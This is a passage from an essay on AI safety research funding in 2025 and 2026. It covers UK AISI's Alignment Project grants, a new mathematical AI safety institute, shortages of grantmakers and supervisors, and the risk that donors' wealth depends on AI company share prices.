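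By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI. According to Business Today, the company wanted to support conceptual and theoretical research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced AI. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects were chosen.

There was no shortage of interest. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other subjects. UK AISI describes three of them:

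- **Scientist AI:** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also keeps track of where a statement came from, so if a website said a herb cured flu, it would record that the website made this claim rather than treat it as a fact.
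- **Rules and memory:** The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that give people good incentives. An auction is a simple case, since its rules affect whether people bid honestly. AI developers have an option that employers lack, because they can make a system forget what it has seen. Bergemann and Morris are studying how to use this to shape its behaviour.
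- **Predictable training:** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. An ordinary optimiser may settle on any of many solutions, and researchers can't easily predict which. Silverstein helped develop a method, based on the physics of a system that conserves energy, that should reach different solutions with known probabilities. The project will test it on larger models and see whether it can steer training towards safer ones.

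Only the economists' project is mainly theory. The other two combine theory with building or testing something, and UK AISI picked all three to show the range of the 60 projects, so we can't infer from them how much of the £27 million went to abstract work. But economists and physicists with established careers were working on alignment, the kind of result that people who worry about the neglect of theory had hoped for. They were doing so before the Hugging Face attack. If alarm helped create this fund, it was the alarm after ChatGPT, and the first grants came almost three years after Britain's original £100 million announcement.

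The money may not last. In February UK AISI said applications for the next round would open in the summer. On its page *The Alignment Project*, written after the first awards, it now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who spent the spring planning a proposal would have had to look for another funder.

### Money for mathematicians

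In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley. Tsimerman had won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, that summer, and had announced before founding the institute that he was joining OpenAI. Jackson's interview with him in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quotes him in its headline, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety"). The institute plans to hire theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics. It aims to have 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

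Coefficient's $10 million grant to the institute was about 1% of what the foundation expected to commit in 2026. At $200,000 a person, 30 mathematicians would cost $6 million a year, so the grant would last 20 months. A hundred mathematicians would cost $20 million a year. The institute is still looking for other funders.

Theorists without a Fields Medal have competed for much smaller sums. Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund received more than 100 applications in its first round and awarded eight of them a total of $132,000. By the end of September, the fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

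Open Philanthropy's plans included theory. One of the five headings in its detailed 2025 *Request for Proposals* is "Trust from first principles". But a heading did not guarantee funding, and researchers doing abstract work still had to persuade a foundation that was mostly funding experiments.

Late money has therefore reached theory, but in small amounts and through very few funders. Even these sums could matter a lot, because thirty full-time mathematicians would be a large group for agent foundations, which averaged about three conference papers a year.

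### Why money takes time to become research

Before a foundation can pay a researcher, somebody has to find the project and judge it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work full time for AI safety, a low-confidence estimate that he says took him 20 minutes. If they handle $1 billion a year, each has to give out $17 million to $33 million on average, or roughly $70,000 to $140,000 every working day.

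In two and a half years of making grants at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, as saying a new AI grantmaker would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

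Hazell and 80,000 Hours were both trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so they had reasons to stress the shortage. Delays elsewhere suggest that the shortage is real. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had promised decisions on two AI safety calls in the summer of 2026. Manifund found that the foundation had announced no awards from either call by 1 November. The head of the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds admitted that its 2026 process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended did not go ahead.

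More grantmakers would not help much if there were few good projects to fund. By early 2025, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, was also blaming a lack of staff. But he added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes good projects becoming more common over the three times he helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he struggled to find applicants worth funding. In 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many strong ones were outgrowing what the fund could give them. He spent well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate all the promising applications.

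The smallest projects were still short of money. In 2026, a new programme called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those 58 at the programme's average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million. Coefficient could easily afford that, but assessing dozens of small grants may take as much staff time as assessing several large ones.

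Organisations also take time to grow. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by some Stanford students that later became MATS. It started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it was training about 100 people at a time. A donor who discovered AI safety in 2026 could pay for more places at MATS only because somebody had paid for the first five places years earlier.

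Even successful groups have grown more slowly than funding. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, grew from eight people in May 2023 to about forty three years later, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Coefficient's commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew almost sixfold in two years. If every group tried to hire fast enough to keep up, they would mostly be recruiting each other's staff.

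New researchers need supervision too. A young mathematician with a three-year stipend could spend most of those years on a problem an experienced colleague would have recognised as a dead end. A senior researcher who supervises ten people has little time left for research, and training more supervisors takes years. The shortage of supervisors may be the hardest limit for theory, where beginners can't run an experiment to find out that an idea is wrong. Tsimerman's institute will have to introduce dozens of mathematicians to a subject in which few people are qualified to guide them.

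Computing power is one of the most common forms of new support, and theorists gain the least from it. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits for work on models that anyone can download. The credits could pay for a valuable experiment but not a mathematician's rent. The same is true of most of Nvidia's $250 million.

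### If AI shares fall

AI safety could go through the same cycle of "panic and neglect" as public health. It also has the problem that many of its donors own stakes in AI companies. Stan compares independent scrutiny of these companies to a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* for a strategy meeting in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the value or revenue of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI will fall by about 80% within two years. One commenter, who was generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10% given by Anthropic's model Claude. Another suggested asking AI systems to forecast it. These are informal guesses, and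 nobody explained how they had arrived at a number.

Chen suspects that the wealth of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, like that of the OpenAI Foundation and the employees of AI companies, depends heavily on AI. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. A safety group with five donors may therefore be less secure than it looks, because several of them could cut their giving at once. Suppose half its budget comes from Anthropic employees, 30% from Coefficient and 20% from donors with no AI shares. If the employees cut their giving by 80% and Coefficient by a quarter, the group loses nearly half its income.

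If Anthropic's value fell 80% from its listing price, AI safety would still have more money than it did in 2015. The company would be worth about $300 billion, a little less than in February 2026, and its founders' $112 billion pledge would shrink to $22 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, the field would get about $220 million a year instead of $1.1 billion. But a group that had hired people because it expected the larger sum would have to dismiss most of them.

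Chen's commenters disagreed about how much this would matter. One suggested it might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. Another thought a crash would probably mean AI was further from improving itself, and asked whether Chinese companies would stall too. Chen replied that this was probably right, but that Anthropic might also collapse if a government shut it down in favour of a competitor. In that case donors would lose their money while AI kept improving.

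The dot-com crash is a reason to take Chen's worry seriously. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but the number of internet users kept rising. Investors had paid too much for the shares, but they were right that the technology would spread. If AI shares fell in the same way, many people would probably conclude that the danger had been hype too, and safety researchers would lose their donors and the public's attention at the same time.

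One commenter had heard Anthropic employees say that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but did not know whether this was true. If it is, a slowdown would leave governments with less tax revenue and universities with smaller endowments, so neither could easily replace the lost donations.

Some funders are already less exposed to AI companies' fortunes. Astralis refuses AI companies' money, though its donors may still own AI shares. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it will normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund explains that this keeps Coefficient's AI policy work independent of how the companies perform. The policy doesn't protect safety grants from a fall in the donors' own wealth.

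Abstract research would be fairly cheap to protect. A foundation that spends 4% of its investments each year can usually last indefinitely, so an endowment of $125 million would provide the $5 million a year that 25 theorists cost. The endowment would be about an eighth of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. It would have to hold assets other than AI shares to survive a crash in them.

But a donor who expects AI to transform the world within five years has little reason to pay for theorists in 2050. The endowment would pay out only $25 million over those five years, whereas the donor could spend the entire $125 million on research now.
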